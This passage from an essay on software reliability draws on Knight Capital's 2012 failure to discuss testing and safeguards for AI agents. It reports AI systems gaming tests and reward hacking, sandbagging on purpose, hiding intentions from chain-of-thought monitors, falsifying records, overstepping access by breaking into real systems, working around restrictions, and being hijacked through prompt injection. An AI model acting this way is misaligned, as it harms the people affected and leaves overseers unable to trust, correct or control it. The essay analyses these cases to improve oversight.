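|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.58 | 0.70 |

Training favours the honest answer at the lower weight and the flattering one at the higher weight. The two tie when w is about 0.43, but a programmer inspecting the training code would find nothing special about that number, and the code would work correctly on either side of it.

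User ratings were only one possible cause. The update also changed the model's use of memory and the freshness of its data, among other things. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. It had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI could separate the causes by training versions with different combinations of the changes and comparing them. Three changes allow eight combinations, and the update contained more than three. OpenAI's account of 2 May reports no such comparison.

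A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator suggested a different cause, the model's hidden system prompt. According to Fortune (2025), Pliny claimed to have extracted the updated model's prompt, compared it with the one in use after the rollback, and found changes that could have caused the flattery. This comparison is weak evidence, because OpenAI had rewritten the prompt on Sunday night as an emergency measure, so the two versions could differ even if the prompt had nothing to do with the original problem. An easy test would have been to give the restored model the suspect prompt and see whether the flattery returned.

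By one standard, OpenAI had found the root cause, since removing the update would have prevented the failure. But an update combines many changes. OpenAI had good reason to expect that the old model would not flatter people as the new one had, but much less reason to expect the same of its next update, which would also combine many changes. Ezell and colleagues note that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI.

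The episode also fits more than one of the three views. Willison called it a "personality bug". Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune that the company had released a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it", which is close to a definition of misalignment. He cited OpenAI's published guidelines for the model, which included an instruction not to be sycophantic. If the longer account is right, both descriptions are fair, because engineers chose the wrong weights for their signals and training then produced a model with a tendency they did not want.

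### Training a behaviour away

For a lasting repair, OpenAI planned to adjust its training to discourage sycophancy and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This is a reasonable response to its best guess about the cause, but a less certain fix than correcting a line of code, because further training changes the same weights that produce all the model's other behaviour.

Ezell and colleagues collect several examples of fixes that have side effects. Rewarding a model for refusing malicious requests may make it refuse harmless ones too. Researchers can edit a model's parameters directly, guided by studies of its internal workings, but some of these edits make it noticeably worse at unrelated tests. Retraining can also target a mechanism that researchers understand. For example, a change to the usual word-prediction task can greatly reduce how much of its training text a model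 memorises.

The most worrying side effect concerns reward hacking. In research on OpenAI's models that Ezell and colleagues cite, a model often wrote in its chain of thought that it planned to cheat. Penalizing the model strongly for writing this could teach it to hide its intentions rather than stop cheating, which would make the next failure harder to investigate. By contrast, correcting Knight's share counter would have left the router's records as accurate as before.

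OpenAI's repairs after the Hugging Face attack include much closer monitoring of its agents' chains of thought, tool use and actions, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Monitoring can catch an attack early, but it doesn't remove the tendency behind it, and it is much less useful if training has taught a model to keep its plans out of its written reasoning.

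### How far researchers can trace behaviour

Some behaviour of trained models can still be traced to a specific cause. In May 2025, two months before the "MechaHitler" episode, Grok began to mention an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI attributed this to a change in the system prompt that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. That explanation is about as direct as the one for Power Peg, since the instruction concerned the behaviour that users saw. Vaid likewise traced seemingly spontaneous cheating to one sentence in the agents' instructions.

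Researchers have also traced behaviour to training data. In a controlled experiment of the kind METR recommends, Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code caused broad misalignment only when the examples appeared to deceive the user. Zhang and colleagues found early signs of the same effect in the model's activations.

In these experiments, however, the researchers chose a change and then looked for its effects. Betley and colleagues knew where to look because they had added only a small set of examples to a finished model. A company investigating an accident has to work backwards from the behaviour through a vastly larger training history, in which several causes may have acted together. Even with GPT-4o, where OpenAI knew which update had introduced the problem, the company publicly identified only changes that "may have played a part".

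An investigator of the Hugging Face attack would at least have good leads, including the training in collaboration and the broken tasks that rewarded agents for breaking rules. The obvious next step would be to train similar models without one of these and give them the same impossible tasks. But the investigator would need to compare the results with the original model, which OpenAI has locked away.

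## What testing can show before release

Anyone investigating the Hugging Face attack at least knows which behaviour to explain. Developers testing a system before release have to guess what might go wrong and, if the tests find no problems, decide how much they can conclude from that.

### The test Knight did not run

A unit test checks one small piece of a program by itself. A regression test repeats an earlier test after a change to check that what worked before still works. Coverage measures how much of the program the tests have run, usually as a share of its lines or of its branches, the alternative paths it can take at each decision. If a program has 1,000 lines and the tests run 800 of them, line coverage is 80%, and the tests provide no evidence about the other 200 lines.

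The SEC concluded that a single regression test in 2005 could have exposed Knight's disabled counter. A programmer would have sent Power Peg an order for 1,000 shares in a test environment, reported back ten executions of 100 shares each, and checked whether an eleventh lot went out. The test had to include the connection between the counter and Power Peg, because a unit test of the counter alone might well have passed. Knight had moved the counter for use in another application, and it may have counted correctly there.

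A coverage report could also have helped by listing Power Peg as code that no test ran. But coverage records only which lines ran, not whether the tests checked the right result. A test that sent Power Peg an order and checked only the first lot would have run most of its lines and passed. Line coverage also doesn't measure timing, which determined whether a correction on the Therac-25 was harmless or fatal.

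### Why one prompt does not stand for the next

In a program like Knight's router, one test can cover many cases. Orders for 1,000 shares and 5,000 shares go through the same instructions, so a tester who has read the code and seen one order handled correctly has good reason to expect the same of the other. The tester needs further tests mainly where the program branches, for example when an order is not a multiple of 100 shares.

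Testers of a language model cannot rely on one prompt to stand in for a group of others, because nobody can tell from the weights which prompts the model will treat alike. They also learn almost nothing from code coverage. The software that runs the model carries out much the same multiplications whatever the prompt, so a single prompt covers nearly all the code, even though the numbers being multiplied differ from prompt to prompt.

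There are also far too many prompts to try. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, the number of possible 20-word prompts is:

10,000²⁰ = 10⁸⁰

Nearly all of these inputs are gibberish, but if only one in 10⁵⁰ made sense, there would still be 10³⁰ to test. Testers can therefore only test a sample and draw statistical conclusions from it.

### What a clean record allows

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its tasks, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

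(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one tester in twenty would get a clean record.

| Runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
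| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

After 1,000 test runs without a failure, the system may still fail 3,000 times in a million uses. It may also never fail, but 1,000 runs cannot establish that.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. A tester who runs 100 prompts ten times each has 1,000 runs, but if the model answers each prompt nearly the same way every time, those runs contain little more information than 100 would. The limit is then closer to 3% than to 0.3%. Failures can also be linked after release. In Vaid's networks, agents with a cheating neighbour cheated far more often than the others. Tests of agents working alone would have missed most of this cheating, and a company that had planned for a few scattered failures would have faced many at once.

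The calculation also assumes that test conditions resemble those in use. Ariane 5's guidance unit passed rigorous tests that left out the rocket's flight path, and OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update passed its tests before users complained about it. In such cases, 3/n limits the failure rate only under the test conditions, and running the same test a million times would not show how often the system fails in use.

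### A million years of testing

Conventional software has the same difficulty. In 1993, Butler and Finelli of NASA analyzed it for systems such as aircraft controls in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Software does not wear out, so in one sense it is correct or incorrect from the start. But its inputs arrive more or less at random, so a faulty program also fails at random. Butler and Finelli can therefore use the same formula, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, for the chance of at least one failure in n inputs.

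Engineers have usually required life-critical systems to have a failure probability of no more than 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ on a mission of one to ten hours. By the 3/n rule, showing a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour flight would take 3 billion flights without a failure, or about 3.4 million years of flying. Butler and Finelli calculated how long testers should expect to wait for one failure. A test that ends at the first failure is the shortest possible, but it is statistically poor.

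| Copies under test at once | Expected length of the test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Two other approaches also fail. The first is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug and on 0.08% after they had removed six. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target failure rate, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The second is to have separate teams write versions of the program and use the output that most versions agree on. This helps only if the versions fail independently, and Butler and Finelli argue that no feasible experiment could establish independence at such low failure rates.

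Their calculation assumes a constant failure rate. They point out that if the rate changes as the system runs, testing takes even longer, because testers have to start the system from many different points in its mission. The Patriot battery at Dhahran, for example, had a chance of missing a Scud that depended on how many hours it had been running.

Ashmore (2014) is less pessimistic, arguing in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood partly agrees, accepting in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that engineers can justify some claims scientifically, but only for "relatively modest" levels of reliability.

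A modest level of reliability may not be enough even for a chatbot, which does not fly aircraft, because it is used so many times. A service that has passed 10,000 independent runs and handles 100 million requests a day could still fail 30,000 times a day. Checking the answers is also slow. Butler and Finelli noted that deciding whether an output is correct often takes much longer than producing it. Their programs had correct outputs to compare with, but a grader of open-ended answers often has to make a judgement instead.

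### Cheating as a measured rate

In conventional testing, the same input should give the same result. Programmers call a test "flaky" if it passes on some runs and fails on others, and they usually try to repair it. With an AI agent, such variation is normal, so testers report how often the agent misbehaves.

Gray Swan, a testing company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For reward hacking, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and did not report it.

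| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The differences between the best and worst models are far too large to be chance, but those among the better models are less certain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and neither the tracker's summary nor Faisal gives the total number of runs per model. An average also doesn't show whether a model's cheating is concentrated in particular scenarios. A model that cheats in about one in 25 runs of every scenario scores 4%, and so does a model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the other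 24, though the second would be much easier to guard against.

Opus 5.5 never cheated in Vaid's experiments, which is compatible with Gray Swan's result. For the 84 runs in which the model saw an accepted cheat, the 3/n upper limit on its cheating rate is about 3.6%, and the range below it overlaps with Gray Swan's interval. The tasks were also different. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 models and reported cheating rates from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1. That zero also needs caution, because how much it shows depends on the number of runs.

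Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they do not end up in training data. It pays for the public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers, and it has a written policy to address this possible conflict of interest. Published rates are still useful to companies that build on other firms' models. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 downstream developers and surveyed 86, and found that a lack of standard benchmarks was one of their difficulties.

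### Telling a model not to cheat

A measured rate also depends on the wording of the task. In *Every Model Cheats*, a study by the security company Dreadnode, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. Without any warning against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the exercises but solved only 26.1% honestly. In the other passes they cheated, for example by searching the internet for published solutions or reading the answer from the testing system's files.

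Telling the models to solve the exercises legitimately did not stop the cheating. Dreadnode then listed the forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. Under the strictest wording, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, and the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the testing system. In four models, the stricter instructions increased cheating.

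Some of the four increases may be due to chance. Dreadnode audited 1,518 runs, which equals 22 models × 23 exercises × 3 wordings, so each model apparently attempted each exercise once under each wording. One extra cheat would then raise a model's rate by more than four percentage points. With so few runs, a model with no cheated passes in its 23 strict runs could still have a true rate of about 12%. The overall fall is much better supported because it is based on about 500 runs for each wording.

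AI systems are difficult to test because a result obtained with one set of instructions may not hold for another. Knight's router would have handled an order for 1,000 shares the same way regardless of how the customer worded the request.

### Models that recognise a test

The most serious objection to testing AI is that a model may recognise a test and behave differently in it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

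A model can also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, cite a case in which OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalized for doing too well in physics, "So we should intentionally answer incorrectly." In another case, o3 considered underperforming but answered honestly. The score in the second case was accurate, but it did not show that the model had considered underperforming.

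An invented example shows what recognition does to the statistics. Suppose a model behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and recognises 90% of them. Of 1,000 clean runs, only 100 then say anything about its conduct in ordinary use:

upper limit = 3 ÷ (1,000 × 0.1) = 3%

This is ten times the apparent limit of 0.3%. If the model recognised every test, the runs would set no limit. Testers do not know what share of the tests the model recognises, so they cannot correct for it.

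Conventional software can also detect when it is being tested. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 that its diesel cars contained software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Engineers had written that software deliberately, and investigators could find it in the code. A language model, however, could learn to detect tests without anyone programming it to, because its training data includes a great deal about how people test AI.

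A model can also mistake real systems for a simulation, and if it behaves worse in simulations, it can do real damage. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during hacking tests. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the tests were misconfigured and the systems were real.

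### Training data that passes inspection

Screening training data for harmful examples can't fully make up for the uncertainty of testing a finished model, because a screen rejects only what its designers thought to look for. In an experiment by Betley and colleagues, training GPT-4o on examples of insecure code made it misaligned on questions unrelated to programming. The examples contained nothing else objectionable, so a screen for hateful or violent text would probably have passed them.

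Someone who wanted to corrupt a model could also keep rewriting harmful data until the screen accepted it. A long clean record would be weak evidence that the screen could stop such an attack, because the 3/n rule assumes that inputs arrive at random, and an attacker looks for the ones that get through.

### What a score leaves out

Most tests of AI agents record only whether the agent completed the task. They give the same mark to an agent that fails because of a small typing error and one that fails by deleting a whole branch of a project. Kirgis and colleagues argue that testers also need to read the logs, the full record of an agent's instructions, reasoning, actions and results. Kapoor and Narayanan, who defend the engineering view, both worked on the paper.

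They tried this on τ-Bench Airline, a test in which an agent handles customer service for an airline. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and must follow a written policy. The agent's score is the share of tasks it would complete in all five attempts. This measure is demanding because an agent that succeeds on a task 80% of the time has only a 33% chance of succeeding five times in a row (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

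Of the 50 tasks, 25 were faulty. In nine, the official answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight gave the simulated customer ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Removing these tasks raised the average score of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some rise was to be expected, because the search began with tasks that almost every agent failed. But the researchers checked each fault by hand, and another team had independently found many of the same problems.

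The logs also showed differences between models that were not visible in their scores. In 13 of the sound tasks, the simulated customer pressed the agent to break the airline's policy. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly the same score, but customers were about four times as likely to talk GPT-4 Turbo into an improper refund, credit or upgrade.

Test scores can be too high as well as too low. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found cheating in all of its tests of what models can do. CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, used a language model to search its own logs and found agents that had looked up leaked solutions or exploited the grader. Regression tests of conventional software can also pass for the wrong reason, but usually not because the program searched for a way to cheat.

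There are too many logs for people to read, so other models do most of the reading, and they can make mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting a particular behaviour in a log is much easier than carrying out the task. This seems a little optimistic, given that the AI readers used by Wijk and colleagues played down a deceptive act by an agent at Hugging Face.

Investigators can also easily search the wrong logs. Anthropic first looked for break-ins in about 141,000 transcripts and found three, but it had overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access, which contained the fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This wider search found no further cases as serious. It took place after the break-ins, one of which dated from January.

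### Proof instead of samples

Formal verification avoids the problem of sampling, because a proof can cover every input at once. For a simplified version of Knight's router, in which exchanges execute every lot, an engineer would want to prove that this is always true:

shares sent so far ≤ size of parent order

The total sent cannot exceed the order at the start, when the router has sent nothing. Before each lot, the router checks that the total including that lot would not exceed the order, and after sending the lot, it adds it to the count. The total therefore stays within the order for any size of order and any number of lots. After Knight moved the counter in 2005, Power Peg no longer had an up-to-date count, so an engineer who repeated the proof would have been unable to complete that step, and would have found the problem without having to think of a test order. The proof would not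 have revealed that the eighth server lacked the new code, because the proof covers the code and not where a technician installed it.

In *Design for Validation*, also from NASA, Johnson and Butler argue that life-critical systems require this kind of mathematical rigour, but that it is practical only if engineers design the system for it. To analyse reliability accurately, they also want few interacting components and simple interactions between component failures. A large language model is close to the opposite, because training adjusts its billions of weights together.

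Researchers have proved some properties of small neural networks, for example that no slight change to a particular image will alter the label a network gives it. That property is easy to state mathematically, but nobody knows how to do the same for "never helps with a crime" or "does not flatter the user". For a language model, the lack of a specification is therefore at least as great an obstacle to proof as the number of weights.

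Proofs are more promising for the ordinary code around a model. If engineers prove that a database rejects every delete request from a read-only account, the result holds for all 10⁸⁰ prompts because it does not depend on what the model writes.

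## Limits, permissions and shutdown: which safeguards carry over

Many safeguards work even when nobody knows the cause of a failure. For example, a database can reject every delete request from a read-only account, whatever the reason for the request. Such safeguards are attractive for trained models because the causes of a model's failures are hard to find and tests reveal only some of the failures beforehand. Knight Capital had set a limit of this kind before August 2012 but had not connected it to anything that could stop an order.

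### The $2 million limit

Knight's unwanted purchases and short sales over 45 minutes, or 2,700 seconds, give an average rate:

total positions = $3.5 billion + $3.15 billion = $6.65 billion

average rate = $6.65 billion ÷ 2,700 ≈ $2.46 million per second

time to reach $2 million = 2 ÷ 2.46 ≈ 0.8 seconds

The $2 million limit on account 33 was a gross limit, so purchases and short sales both counted towards it. Had Knight connected it to the router, it would have stopped the orders within a second at the average rate of trading. Knight lost about 6.9% of the combined value of the positions. Applying the same percentage to smaller positions gives a rough estimate of the loss from each delay.

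| Time until the orders stop | Positions by then | Loss at 6.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 seconds | $2 million | $0.14 million |
| 10 seconds | $25 million | $1.7 million |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

The early losses were probably smaller than this, because Knight's own trading moved the prices and it had traded less by then. The rate also varied during the morning. But if the router had started at a tenth of the average rate, the limit would still have triggered after about eight seconds.

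A position limit that counts only completed trades takes effect late, because orders already at the exchanges can still go through. The SEC found that the limits Knight set for some of its trading groups ignored outstanding orders in this way. A limit can also stop legitimate orders if it is set too low. Account 33 held positions from several sources, and the router handled about 1% of all trading in listed American shares, so a low limit would have interrupted customers' trading on ordinary days. Knight could have avoided this by setting the limit much higher. A limit of $50 million instead of $2 million would still have taken effect after about 20 seconds.

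The calculation does not refer to Power Peg, the reused flag or the missed server, so the limit would have worked just as well against an unforeseen fault that made the router trade too much.

### What to count when an agent acts

A company can give an AI agent a spending limit in much the same way, or cap the number of e-mails it sends or records it deletes. Such a cap helps only if the capped number rises with the harm. Knight's positions did, but many harms from AI come from a single action. *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Anthropic asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On 18 July 2026 the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. A cap of ten forms would have let this one through. The agent at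 PocketOS likewise needed only one request to delete a database. Only a cap of zero would have prevented either accident, and a cap of zero is really a permission setting, since it forbids the action altogether.

A cap also has to apply everywhere the agent can act. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* describes a simulation by the security company Aikido in which an agent booked gym classes. Members could book only a week ahead, but just one part of the booking system enforced this limit. The agent booked further ahead than that in nine of ten runs. Ten runs is a small sample, and an agent may not recognise a limit as a rule if most of the system doesn't enforce it. Either way, the gym's repair is to enforce the limit at the point where the system makes the booking.

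### Permissions

Least privilege would have worked at Knight if it had limited how many shares the router could trade. A separate gateway could have rejected any orders beyond the quantity the customer had requested. Restricting only which systems the router could reach would have done little, because the router needed access to exchanges to send orders. Knight could also have applied the principle by deleting Power Peg in 2003, since the server didn't need a function the firm had stopped using.

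People often use an AI agent because they do not know in advance which steps a task will take. They may then grant it broad access to be safe, which is the opposite of what the principle requires. The UK's AI Security Institute used to give models internet access as standard in its hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the company's model Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organisations. The model's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute no longer gives that access as standard, a change it could make without finding out why the model acted this way in those nine runs and not in the other 34.

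### Reversing the damage

The New York Stock Exchange cancelled Knight's trades in only a few stocks. For the rest, the firm had to sell what it had bought and buy back what it had sold, at prices its own orders had distorted, which in effect cost it the $460 million.

Damage is easier to undo when an agent works on files or databases, because a company can keep old copies. The copies have to be out of the agent's reach and recent enough to be useful, and PocketOS had trouble with both. Backups can't undo other actions, such as revealing a secret or sending a message that someone has already read.

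Someone also has to learn of an error before it can be reversed. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that Anthropic informed the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The police can discard a tip quickly once they know it is false, but they could have spent a lot of time on this one in 81 days.

### Staged release

Knight installed its new program on its servers in stages over several days, but this gave no protection because the servers all began receiving the new orders on the same morning. Knight also needed to introduce the orders in stages.

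The benefit would have been considerable. The 212 customer orders produced $6.65 billion of positions, or about $31 million each:

rate for one order = $31.4 million ÷ 2,700 ≈ $11,600 per second

time for one order to reach $2 million ≈ 172 seconds

If Knight had begun by sending a single order to each server, staff would have had nearly three minutes to notice the problem before account 33 reached its limit, instead of less than a second. Someone would still have had to watch. Pre-market orders had in effect given Knight an accidental trial, and nobody acted on the 97 e-mails it produced.

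A developer can release a new model to a small share of users in the same way. This works well for failures that are frequent and obvious. If a model does something destructive in one task out of 10,000, a trial of 1,000 tasks has about a 9.5% chance of revealing it. A trial of 30,000 tasks raises the chance to about 95%, provided that somebody recognises the failure. The flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o took a few days to become clear even with the public using it, and users who enjoy flattery have little reason to complain.

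### A second reviewer

A second technician at Knight could easily have checked the work by comparing the eight servers. The servers were meant to contain the same program, so any difference was a mistake.

Some checks on AI agents are just as easy. In September 2026, Anthropic reported four break-ins that a second engineer could have prevented by testing the internet connection before the runs began. The engineer would not have needed to understand the model. The faulty setup was an installation mistake much like Knight's.

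Reviewing an agent's actions is harder, because there is usually no correct copy to compare them with. The reviewer has to judge whether each action makes sense, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect reviewers to start approving actions without checking them. Companies have also been removing the reviewer. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that since mid-August 2026 Anthropic's coding agent has by default chosen and run its tools without asking. A researcher took control of it through a web page that it had to summarise. Each step was defensible by itself, but "Nobody approved the chain." A reviewer who saw one step at a time might well have approved them all.

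Human review is most useful for actions that are rare and hard to reverse, such as deleting a live database or submitting a form to the police. Reviewers can give these proper attention if they do not also have to approve hundreds of trivial ones.

### Alerts and the authority to disconnect

Knight's 97 e-mails were early and accurate, but no one was assigned to respond to them. The SEC thought that monitoring them could have prevented the accident.

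With AI agents, the problem is to pick out the few actions that deserve an alert. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day and its monitor wrongly flags one in a thousand. At five minutes each, the 1,000 false alarms would take about 83 hours to check, which is a full day's work for ten people. Under that load, staff could easily overlook a real alarm, as Knight's staff overlooked the e-mails.

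Anthropic has tried to reduce its dependence on a quick human response. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier, a program that sorts actions into categories as they happen. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly obtains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. This is close to a circuit breaker, but it depends on a judgement about the model's behaviour, which can be wrong, whereas a correctly programmed check will always detect a total above $2 million. The classifier is also designed to detect particular kinds of trouble, and it would probably not have stopped the false tip, because the agent that sent it was supposed to be using real websites.

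Whoever receives an alert needs permission to stop the system before anyone has found the cause. Knight's technology team had no guidance on this and tried to diagnose the router while it kept trading, adding about $148 million of positions each minute. By the estimate above, disconnecting at 9:35 would have kept the loss near $50 million. It would also have interrupted service to customers on the first day of a new programme, so an employee without clear authority had good reason to hesitate.

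Disconnecting an agent can take more than one step, because it may run in many copies, hold passwords to other companies' systems or have started programs elsewhere that keep running after it stops. The operator needs a list of all these before an emergency. A partial shutdown may achieve little, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when new agents replaced an erased message board within days.

### When a restriction becomes an obstacle

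Knight's router did not work around its staff's attempts to stop it, but an AI agent may look for a way around a restriction that keeps it from finishing a task.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes unintended actions by Claude on real websites, some belonging to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Anthropic sorted the cases into four groups. In two of them, Claude worked around a restriction, either on access to data or in one of its own tools. In another, it exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and in the last it submitted sensitive forms. Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and many of the details to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

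The company found minimal real-world impact and considers these cases much less serious than the break-ins it reported earlier, but they are still relevant to the design of safeguards. Suppose a system has 100 ways to reach some data and engineers have closed 99. A faulty program that picks one at random gets through 1% of the time. An agent that keeps trying different ways will eventually find the open one, so the same safeguard offers almost no protection against it. Engineers who protect systems against human intruders already plan for this. Their methods are a better model for AI agents than Knight's market controls, which only had to catch accidents.

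The false tip does not fit this pattern, because the agent did not have to get around anything to send it. The website invited tips, so the accident came from a missing limit, as Knight's did.

*Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports that Anthropic responded by switching off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it is confident it can control its agents. According to the article, Anthropic admitted that it had found the problems in a review of its models' activity that began in July, so it had not known about them as they happened. It also acknowledged that its alignment training was not yet sufficient for skills such as search and computer use.

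Anthropic could not rely on its models to respect every restriction, so it used a conventional remedy and cut off their internet access, as Knight could have disconnected its router. Such a limit is hard to get around because it leaves no partial access to exploit, although the September break-ins show that somebody must check that the connection is really off. Without live internet access, however, evaluators cannot fully test how an agent behaves online, which is partly what customers buy agents for. The suspension covers Anthropic's evaluations, not its customers' work.

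### Who has to be told

Anthropic's October report was voluntary, and the two best-known laws on reporting AI incidents would probably not have required it. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must inform an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

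The definition is narrow. It covers death or injury after a developer loses control of a model or someone tampers with or steals its weights. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, more than twice Knight's loss. A model that deceives its own developer to evade monitoring is covered too, but only if this happens outside tests meant to provoke such deception and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The false police tip clearly does not qualify, but the attack on Hugging Face arguably does, since some agents tried to falsify records during a test of hacking rather than deception.

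Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The provider must also investigate, and must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. Knight's staff changed seven servers during their accident, which shows why such a rule is useful, but it should not delay an emergency shutdown.

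The EU AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, in most cases to December 2027 at the latest. Article 73 would then have little to apply to until those rules take effect. Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general-purpose models have separately been required to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

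Both laws concentrate on serious harm, which is sensible for responding to emergencies but less useful for preventing them. Knight's $7.5 million accident of October 2011 was the best warning the firm received, yet it would have fallen below almost any threshold.

### Auditors by 31 December

The US federal government has so far relied on a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December the companies agreed to hire external safety auditors by the 31st and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Each company must also form an internal team to monitor its models,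 but Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that the accord has no penalty for missing the deadline.

Knight's settlement required it to accept an outside reviewer on stricter terms. Knight paid for an independent consultant to whom the SEC's staff did not object. The consultant had to examine Knight's order routers, its plans for handling incidents, the automatic link between its capital limits and its orders, and how it developed and installed software. The consultant sent a written report to both Knight and the SEC. If Knight thought a recommendation too burdensome, it had to propose another way to achieve the same aim.

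The SEC also found problems with how Knight reviewed its controls. Staff disagreed about whether some of the firm's written review procedures required them to evaluate the controls or only to confirm that they existed. The firm's description of its systems was so incomplete that reviewers had to spend considerable time correcting it before they could evaluate anything. AI companies could easily repeat these mistakes, especially as the accord's deadline for hiring auditors falls before its dates for control standards. An auditor learns much more by staging a harmful action and timing how long it takes someone to stop the agent than by confirming that a company has a monitoring system.

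### Investigating without blame

Aviation offers another model. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs international air travel, the sole purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents separately from the regulator, and the law bars parties from using its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. NASA has also run a confidential reporting system since 1976. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to it can usually avoid a penalty if the violation did not involve a crime or an accident.

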